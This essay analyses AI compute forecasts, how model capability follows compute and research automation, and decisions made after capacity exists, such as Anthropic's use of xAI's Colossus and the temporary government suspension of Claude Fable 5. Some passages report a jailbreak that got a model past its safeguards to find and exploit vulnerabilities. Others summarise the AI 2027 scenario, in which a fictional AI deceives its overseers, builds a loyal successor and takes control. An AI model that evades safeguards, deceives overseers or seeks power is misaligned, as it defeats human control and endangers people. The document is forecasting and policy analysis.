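For 2027, construction delays matter about as much as the growth forecast. From 2029 the growth forecast matters most, and it can change the 2031 share by a factor of about eight. Chip life also matters by 2031, because even chips installed in 2028 would be gone if chips lasted three years. The size of today's stock is uncertain but has little effect on the shares, because most of the other figures would shrink in proportion if the world had only 30 million H100-equivalents.

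The chances in the formula are averages, and projects don't fail independently. A credit crunch or a war over Taiwan would delay many sites at once, while a good year for lenders and equipment makers would help nearly all of them. So the actual total for 2027 could be well above or below 64 million even if 80 percent is the right average.

Electrical capacity is more settled than compute, because buildings and grid connections outlast the chips. Today's capacity is 34 GW, with another 30 GW under construction and 15 GW under contract. Applying the same discounts to those last two figures brings the total to about 68 GW. That is about a fifth of the 320 GW in the central forecast for 2031, compared with 8 percent for compute.

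### Do bigger projects take longer?

If lead times lengthened as the industry grew, companies would have to order more of each year's compute further ahead, and the settled share would rise. Epoch AI predicted something like this in 2025, with a model that matches each level of investment by a single AI developer to the step that takes longest.

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
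|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to a project's lead time. OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. In the model, longer lead times delay that to about 2035. Growing from $15 billion to a trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so the extra lead time on the last project would explain only about two years of the delay. The rest comes from investors waiting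 for returns before each new round, so every delay pushes back all the later rounds.

Epoch AI listed several reasons the slowdown might be smaller. Investors may not need to wait for a product if early tests can predict its value. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and governments could pay to speed things up. Automation might also shorten construction. The size of the effect was uncertain, since the article gives a year per tenfold increase in one place and eight months in another, with four months as a possibility. The model also covers a developer's whole stock of compute, so a company could keep enlarging its training runs for another year or two by taking capacity from other uses.

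The slowdown has not appeared so far. OpenAI's data center capacity roughly tripled in 2025, to 1.9 GW, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the $15 billion of compute in Epoch AI's model would become a trillion dollars' worth in early 2030, the same as if lead times had not lengthened. OpenAI's plans could still slip, and its contracts give little indication of how firm they are.

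Construction has also sped up. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Hyperion to be ready in late 2029 or 2030. It now expects the campus to be complete in 2028, with 1.6 GW of computing equipment. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) found that, of the 138 projects it studied, those that broke ground were taking five months less to build than before. Build times still vary widely, from just over a year to about 3.6 years in Epoch AI's data, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

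An older forecast of site size also looks too cautious. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the power of the largest AI supercomputers was doubling every year, and forecast that it would reach 9 GW in 2030. The record for a single data center has since doubled every ten months. Known projects are too small to sustain that pace for much longer. Colossus 2 already has 1.25 GW, so the record would have to pass 4 GW by mid-2028, but the largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date is Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2.3 GW. The list leaves out sites where construction has not begun, so a larger one could appear, but it would have to be built very quickly.

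The model looks strongest on chip factories, where spending more has done little to shorten lead times. The factories that will supply most of the chips for 2029 are therefore already under construction or in TSMC's plans. They limit how much compute companies can add that year, even though firm commitments cover only about a third of the total in the central forecast.

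## How closely AI capability follows compute

Even a perfect forecast of the world's compute in 2029 would not be enough to predict what AI systems can do that year, because capability also depends on how well developers use it. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

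### Two inputs that are hard to separate

A developer can build a more capable model by using more calculations in training, or by getting more out of each calculation with better methods, such as new network designs, cleaner training data and new ways of refining a trained model. A method that reaches the same result with half the calculations has the same effect as doubling the chips, so researchers multiply the number of calculations by the efficiency of the methods and call the product *effective compute*.

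Methods have improved quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on a basic test of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Better methods depend partly on chips, because researchers find them by running experiments. Some methods are also worthwhile only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each input, might make a run of 10<sup>20</sup> calculations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations four times as efficient. A company that could afford only the small run would have little reason to adopt the design.

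Epoch AI suspects that much of the measured efficiency gain comes from scaling up a handful of methods like this, and that most of the overall progress may be due to better data. It also warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of progress almost tenfold.

### A model in which compute sets the pace

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It measures capability by METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate.

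Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* the compute used for training, *E* the compute used for experiments, and *A* the quality of methods. The model starts from two assumptions. The time horizon depends only on effective compute:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

and methods improve at a rate that depends on experiments and on how good the methods already are:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

A larger *β* means that ideas get harder to find faster as methods improve. A larger *λ* means that extra experiments help more.

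Dividing the last equation by *A* shows that methods grow at a rate proportional to *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>/*A*<sup>*β*</sup>. That rate stays steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Writing *g* for a growth rate, this means *λg<sub>E</sub>* = *βg<sub>A</sub>*, or

*g<sub>A</sub>* = (*λ*/*β*) *g<sub>E</sub>*

Methods therefore improve in proportion to the growth of experiments. Whitfill and colleagues next assume that *F* is a power law, so that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. With *γ* as the exponent,

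*g<sub>Y</sub>* = *γ*(*g<sub>C</sub>* + *g<sub>A</sub>*) = *γ*(*g<sub>C</sub>* + (*λ*/*β*) *g<sub>E</sub>*)

If the developer also keeps the same split between training and experiments, both grow at the rate of its total research compute, *g*, and the equation becomes

*g<sub>Y</sub>* = *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*) *g*

Everything in front of *g* is constant, so if compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

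The conclusion depends heavily on the equation for methods, which includes experiments as an input but not researchers. In this model, a company that hired a million brilliant AI researchers without adding chips would gain nothing. The model therefore assumes away a *software-only acceleration*, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such acceleration begins.

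Another version of the analysis includes human researchers. There, halving compute growth cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent, almost as much as before. But this version assumes OpenAI's staff grows at the usual 1.6-fold a year, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI suddenly multiplied the research labor.

To test the power law, they compared Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models that shared the same methods but differed in size. A single slope fitted both families well across about four orders of magnitude of training compute. With methods held fixed, doubling the compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37 percent, and a tenfold increase in compute lengthened it 2.8-fold.

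Those gains are too small to explain the historical trend. By subtraction, methods must have improved about 3.5-fold a year and contributed roughly half the growth in time horizons. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year. The fit also flattened somewhat for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

### If compute growth halves

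The growth rate of compute halves when the yearly multiple falls to its square root, for example from fourfold to twofold. In the model, the time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

METR's tasks have become too short to measure the best models precisely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, which METR described as the upper end of what it could measure. METR also publishes a horizon for 80 percent reliability, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes as more useful for deciding how much work to give an AI without checking it. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR put the 80 percent horizon at 1 hour 10 minutes and the 50 percent horizon at about 12 hours.

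The table shows when models would manage a month-long task, taken as 160 hours of work.

| | 50% reliability | 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 hours, April 2026 | 70 minutes, February 2026 |
| Doublings needed | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| Compute growth continues | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Compute growth halves | Early 2030 | Mid-2034 |
| Delay | About 2 years | About 4 years |

The delay is longer at 80 percent reliability because more doublings remain, and each takes seven months longer.

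Whitfill and colleagues applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending to 2030. They assumed that after 2030 growth would continue at its 2029–2030 rate and that chips would keep getting cheaper as before. In their projection, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI can do month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the path to it lies after the slowdown. If the flattening among the largest models is real, the delays would be longer still, with week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability, for instance, arriving seven years late instead of two.

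They describe this scenario as mainly illustrative, and parts of it are already out of date. OpenAI's forecast is from September 2025, and the company has signed several large contracts since. Extending the old trend from the 16-hour measurement also gives month-long tasks in early 2028, about a year before the date given in the paper, so time horizons have probably grown faster than the model predicted. But the slowdown remains plausible. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, and can't keep doing so once they use a large share of all the chips.

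### Twice as fast at Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8) as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's best guess is that AI help with research causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thinks factors other than AI mattered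 more in late 2025.

The size of the speed-up is much less certain than the headline suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. Anthropic's models score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. The scores also cover mainly tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the results may not carry over to messier work.

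Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's reasoning on the most important question here, how much of the acceleration came from AI, and have to trust its judgment. METR took no payment for the work, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. The assessment still deserves considerable weight.

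METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers similar evidence from a small pilot. Researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, each with the help of a randomly assigned Anthropic model. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI models on one narrow task, so it shows that newer models help more, but it doesn't measure how much faster a whole company works.

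The trend had also shifted once before. Epoch AI found that *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have improved two to three times as fast as earlier models on three of four measures, but no faster on the fourth. At about the same time, developers began to use more compute for each answer, so even this change in methods was partly a change in how they used their chips.

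If compute alone set the pace, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, Anthropic would have had to double the growth rate of its research compute to double its rate of progress, for example from fourfold to sixteenfold a year. That seems unlikely, since Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimates that compute is now growing about threefold a year. A speed-up near the bottom of METR's range would fit the model much more easily.

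### How much of the speed-up was compute after all

Doubling a company's rate of progress takes far more than doubling its researchers' speed. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve 3.5-fold, methods would have to improve about three times as fast to double the combined growth rate with compute growth unchanged. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a similar figure of two to three times.

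Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, methods improve at a rate proportional to the square root of labor, so Cotra estimates that a two- to threefold acceleration needs four to nine times as much labor. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up. Allowing for that, Cotra roughly estimates that every Anthropic researcher now does ten days of work in each calendar day.

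Anthropic employees informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold. Such reports are weak evidence. Kwa recalls an earlier METR experiment in which programmers thought AI had sped them up by about 20 percent when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent.

Kwa's own estimate, from July 2026, is lower. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI agents. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, that would make the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa then uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

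research progress = labor<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>

With compute fixed, the 2.8-fold gain speeds up research about 1.8-fold, and doubling research speed would take a 3.5-fold gain. The 3.5-fold figure is well below Cotra's tenfold because it leaves out training compute and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The true gain could be less than 2.8-fold if AI writes longer code than people do, or code that isn't much needed.

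The same formula leads to an objection to METR's 80 percent. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that a company whose researchers have more ideas will want to run more experiments. If AI made researchers *K* times as productive and Anthropic also gave them *K* times as much compute, labor would account for 55 percent of the combined gain and compute for 45 percent. Applying that split to METR's figure attributes 44 percent of the whole acceleration to AI and 36 percent to extra research compute. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but that is separate from research compute.

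The argument is good, but it infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do rather than measuring it. It also assumes that Anthropic could add research compute without paying more per unit. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, AI's share would return to 80 percent only if the price of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute. Anthropic's short-term compute seems to have cost roughly 50 percent extra in the third quarter of 2026, so its price per unit probably did rise, but by less than 2.5-fold per doubling.

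If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's fast year depended partly on chips and buildings ordered earlier, and a company with equally good AI assistants but no spare capacity would have gained less. Better data could settle the question. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs.

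### Would a shortage of experiments stop it?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe how a speed-up in AI progress could sustain itself rather than be temporary. AI systems would improve the methods used to build AI, better methods would produce better AI systems, and those systems would improve the methods faster still, without any new chips.

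Skeptics reply that companies would run short of compute for experiments. How much this matters depends on how easily a company can replace experiments with thought, which economists measure by the *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*. Suppose AI gives a company ten times as much research labor but no extra compute, and that labor and compute matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity (*σ*) | What it means | Gain in research effort |
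|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Labor replaces compute easily | 4.6-fold |
| 1 | In between | 3.2-fold |
| 0.5 | Labor replaces compute poorly | 1.8-fold |
| 0 | Labor can't replace compute at all | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is 0.5, even unlimited labor would only double the research effort when compute is fixed. At any elasticity below 1, a software-only explosion could happen only if each discovery made the next ones so much easier that human researchers could have started an explosion without AI, and hardly anyone believes they could have.

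Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper over that period and researchers more expensive. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per researcher, compute must be easy to substitute for researchers. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would make an intelligence explosion possible.

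But the models also grew, so a useful experiment needed more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, based on the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The cost of these experiments rose faster than the cost of researchers, and the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this version, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

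The data can't show which version is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations from four companies, and some of the wages are estimated from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company and year. As they acknowledge, this is a particular problem for the second version because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

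The main question is whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. If AI researchers became better than people at extrapolating from small tests, they could learn more from the same chips, which would ease the compute shortage. But small tests would miss methods that help only at large scale. James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss this difficulty and a possible shortage of data in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). Davidson doesn't expect a data shortage to stop an intelligence explosion.

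In a separate article, Davidson accepts that such methods weaken the case for an explosion, because past progress may owe more to growing compute than it seems. But he thinks the effect is small if companies measure their progress every few months, presumably because compute doesn't grow much in that time. He doesn't know how the companies measure it, and he asks them to publish the data.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research 2.4 times as productive, instead of the four times required. The 9 percent estimate dates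 from September 2026, before METR's assessment, and they think the figure has been rising.

Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates progress that lets AI do more kinds of research task from progress that makes it cheaper to run on tasks it already does. An intelligence explosion needs both, and one occurred in 49 percent of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run. But the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so the 49 percent does not account for the constraint most likely to prevent an explosion.

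METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This is some evidence against an immediate shortage of experiments, but Anthropic expects its compute to grow greatly in that time. A company that keeps adding chips can speed up for years without showing that it could do so with a fixed number of chips.

### From six weeks to 20 years on the same chips

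Suppose a leading developer's research compute doubles every year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2029, in line with the central forecast for the world, and that the time horizon starts this period at 32 hours, double its April 2026 level. The table shows what the time horizon would be at the end of 2029 under different views of how capability follows compute.

| Assumption | Growth over three years | Time horizon at the end of 2029 |
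|---|---|---|
| Time horizon grows as fast as compute | 8-fold | 256 hours, or about six weeks of work |
| Old trend continues despite slower compute growth | 35-fold | 1,130 hours, or about seven months |
| Progress runs at twice the old trend | 1,250-fold | 40,000 hours, or about 20 years |

Every row assumes the same compute, but the longest horizon is about 160 times the shortest. Changing the compute forecast has a much smaller effect. If the time horizon grows as fast as compute, the slower forecast based on Goldman Sachs's investment figures gives a horizon of about a month of work in 2029, and compute growth of 2.5-fold a year gives about three months.

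The 20-year figure is the most speculative. METR measured a doubled pace on a different index, at one company, for one year. Sustaining that pace for three more years while compute growth slows would require AI to help with research more and more. A 20-year horizon also would not mean that AI could do whatever a person does in 20 years, since METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear test of success. The table omits a self-sustaining acceleration, which could lengthen the time horizon further, and the flattening that Whitfill and colleagues saw in the largest models, which would leave it below six weeks.

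Compute is a better guide to which developers will be ahead at a given moment. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured implies that a company with the same methods and a tenth of the training compute would have a time horizon 2.8 times shorter, which would put it about 11 months behind on the old trend. The gap would be larger if running fewer experiments left the company with worse methods, and smaller if it trained its models on the answers of stronger ones.

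## Choices that remain once the capacity exists

In May 2026 Anthropic began running Claude in a Memphis data center that a competitor, Elon Musk's xAI, had built for its own Grok models. Nobody could have predicted this from the orders for chips or power. Examples like this are the best argument that later choices matter more than early investment. Once the machines work, people still decide who uses them, how to divide them between research and customers, what safeguards a new model needs, and whether to release it.

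### A competitor moves into Colossus

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI early in 2026 and with it Colossus 1, which by then held 220,000 Nvidia chips of several generations. Neowin's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus Supercomputer to solve Claude compute crunch* (2026) reports that on May 6 Anthropic agreed to use the site's full capacity, about 300 megawatts. Musk wrote that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff beforehand and was impressed.

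Anthropic badly needed the machines and had been limiting how much customers could use Claude. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX was to provide the new capacity within the month, whereas even xAI had needed four months to set up Colossus 1.

xAI kept its newer site, Colossus 2, for its own work, but it soon made room for Anthropic there too. According to SpaceX's prospectus, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes, the agreements cover both sites, and xAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 at the time.

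These deals greatly changed Anthropic's position. In the third quarter, short-term compute, apparently most of it from SpaceX, made up about half of Anthropic's compute spending. If it cost 50 percent more per unit than the rest of the company's compute, as Anthropic's accounts suggest, it provided around 40 percent of total capacity. A forecast based only on what Anthropic had ordered by the end of 2025 would have left out all of this short-term capacity.

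The world's total compute hardly changed. Colossus 1 holds at most 1 or 2 percent of it, and the machines stayed in Memphis, under the same laws and on the same power supply. The transfer also required a willing owner with a great many finished chips to spare, and few companies had so many. SpaceX can take the machines back at short notice.

### Research or customers

A developer can use the same accelerator to train a model, test an idea or answer a customer. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, and its cost of revenue, mainly the cost of running models for customers, was $2.4 billion. OpenAI's latest comparable figures cover the first quarter of 2026, when it spent $8.6 billion on research and development and made a gross profit of $2.2 billion, according to 张 (2026) in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*.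 Its revenue was about $5.7 billion, so its cost of revenue was about $3.5 billion.

| | Anthropic, first half of 2026 | OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | About $5.7 billion |
| Research and development | $9.7 billion for compute and infrastructure | $8.6 billion, including staff |
| Cost of revenue | $2.4 billion | About $3.5 billion |
| Research as a share of the last two rows | 80% | 71% |

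The estimate that research took 80 percent of Anthropic's compute spending may be slightly too high. The two amounts behind it add up to $12.1 billion, or 74 percent of revenue, but Zinner puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at 55 percent of revenue, about $9 billion. The lower total fits Anthropic's quarterly accounts better, because the higher one would mean that Anthropic spent less on compute in the second quarter than in the first, even though its business more than doubled. If $9 billion is right and $2.4 billion of it was spent on serving customers, research took 73 percent.

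OpenAI's share is harder to estimate. Its research figure includes salaries, so research probably took less than 71 percent of its compute, unless its cost of revenue also includes large non-compute costs. For each dollar of revenue, OpenAI spent about 61 cents serving customers and Anthropic spent about 15 cents. The two companies may account for free users differently, so the real gap may be smaller.

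If Anthropic had doubled the compute it gave to customers without buying more, research would have lost 25 to 37 percent of its compute, depending on which total is right. Whitfill and colleagues' measurements imply that shrinking training runs by that much, with methods held fixed, would shorten a model's time horizon by 12 to 19 percent. Anthropic would need one or two months to make that up on the old trend. Running fewer experiments would add to the delay later, because methods would improve more slowly.

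The division of compute between customers and research therefore affects customers much more than it affects capability, at least at first. Anthropic could have roughly doubled customers' use of Claude if it had accepted a modest delay to its next model. In the spring of 2026 it mostly limited customers' use instead and kept most of its machines for research.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

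On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive work and released Fable 5 to everyone with much stronger safeguards.

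Some of these safeguards are trained into the model, which learns to decline dangerous requests. Others are *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on these protections by moving staff from other teams.

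Anthropic could make all these choices within weeks and revise them even faster. Goldman (2026) describes in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* how AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" over hidden limits in the new model. Anthropic backed down the day after the launch.

However, safeguards also have limits. Anthropic thinks no developer can currently make a model completely resistant to *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting around its safeguards. It also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. These abilities come from training, so a developer that trains a dangerous model and relies on classifiers has weaker control than one that never trains it.

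Compute could matter for safety if safety work needed a lot of it. Anthropic has promised the US government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research but has not said how much. METR did not get to check how much of the company's compute goes to safety.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US Commerce Department intervened three days after the two models became available. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The government learned of their report, and on June 12 Anthropic received a letter telling it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and announced this the same day in its *Statement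 on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The government used export law, which normally applies to goods and technical information that leave the country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. In three published opinions since 2009, the Commerce Department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. According to S&P Global, a department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

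On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 selected American organizations. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

During the ban, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and these then go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the ban did little to keep these particular abilities from attackers.

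The ban also changed how companies release new models. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. According to DW, OpenAI said on June 26 that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Other companies now know that officials can stop a released model with a letter, though an Anthropic customer has challenged the order in court.

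The order left the chips, buildings, contracts and underlying model intact. Anthropic's compute cost about $5.6 billion that quarter, or roughly $1.2 billion over the 19 days, and it owed most of that regardless of which models were running. It could use the machines for research or for its other models, which the order didn't cover. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, concludes that the return of the two models restored the previous balance among leading AI systems.

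The effect on development is less clear. For two weeks, the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models. If AI help caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, as METR believes, losing that help must have slowed some of its research. Nobody has published an estimate of the slowdown, and two weeks is too short to show up in METR's yearly figures.

Investors had some reason to worry too. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated what Anthropic would be worth 90 days after a share sale, once during the ban and again after it ended. Its pessimistic estimate rose from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion, so on this model the ban mainly made bad outcomes worse. Anthropic has since increased its compute commitments.

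Whether to release a model is the easiest of these choices to change late. An official stopped a release within hours, without changing any data center. But the government reversed that decision within three weeks, and most of its effect disappeared. A withdrawal would have to last much longer, or cover several companies, to change what AI systems can do.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a late decision with far larger consequences. By the fall of 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI system called Agent-4 that does AI research much faster than people can. The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

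In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and by 2030 AI systems have taken control and killed nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4. Researchers catch it deceiving them, shut it down and build more transparent systems that people can control. Humanity survives, although a small group of people holds enormous power.

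Both endings start with the same chips, and OpenBrain has about 20 percent of the world's AI compute in each. In the slowdown ending, the president then forces other American companies to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share to 50 percent. The scenario's forecast puts world compute at about 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, so the company that slows down would have roughly 50 million instead of 20 million, though the transfer adds nothing to the world's total. In both endings robots later build far more computing capacity, but only after the vote that separates them.

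A difference in compute therefore can't explain why one ending is a catastrophe and the other isn't. This is weak evidence about the real world, because Kokotajlo and colleagues chose what would follow from each vote. They wrote the race ending first, then went back to the fork because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. One of Jedlička's objections to other stories about AI is that they include only feedback that makes the risks worse. The scenario avoids this problem, because public alarm leads to a decision that could reduce those risks.

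The vote's importance also depends on two assumptions about compute. The first is that progress can speed up enormously on existing chips. If experiments limit progress as strongly as some of the evidence suggests, Agent-4 would improve more slowly, and the committee would have many chances to change course instead of one. The second is that the United States has far more compute than China, which has about 12 percent of the world's total. OpenBrain is only about two months ahead of its Chinese competitor, and it can slow down partly because it can take over other American companies' machines. Chip orders and export controls from years earlier gave the committee the option to slow down.

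### Do fixed payments force a release?

A defender of the investment claim can accept that companies are free to make these choices but reply that their bills give them all the same incentives. A developer that owes billions for compute needs revenue, so it will release models sooner, test them less and sell to more people. Anthropic's prospectus supports the first step of this argument, since according to Kahn it says that the company must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

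A company owes a fixed payment whether or not it releases a model, so the payment itself, like a sunk cost, shouldn't affect the decision to release. It can still matter in two ways.

The first is that a company that has already paid for compute saves less by waiting:

cost of a month's delay = revenue lost − costs avoided.

Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion and need $400 million of compute each month. If the developer rents that compute only when it needs it, a month's delay costs $600 million. If it has to pay for the compute anyway, the delay costs the full $1 billion. If it can use the idle machines for research worth $300 million, the cost falls to $700 million. Fixed payments therefore make delay more expensive, but much less so for a company that is short of compute and has other uses for it.

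The other way is that a company may run out of cash. At the end of September 2026 Anthropic held almost twice as much cash as it owed over the following year, so delaying one model by a few months would not have threatened its survival. OpenAI is more exposed. It lost around $38.5 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts described in Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. 张 puts OpenAI's irrevocable compute purchases through 2030 at about $665 billion.

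There is no public evidence that fixed payments have changed a decision to release a model. The closest cases all have other explanations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly refused when the government asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. The company removed Fable 5's hidden limits because users objected. At the end of July, OpenAI cut the prices of two versions of GPT-5.6, one of them by 80 percent. A company with spare compute might do this, but 张 attributes the cuts to competition and cautious business customers.

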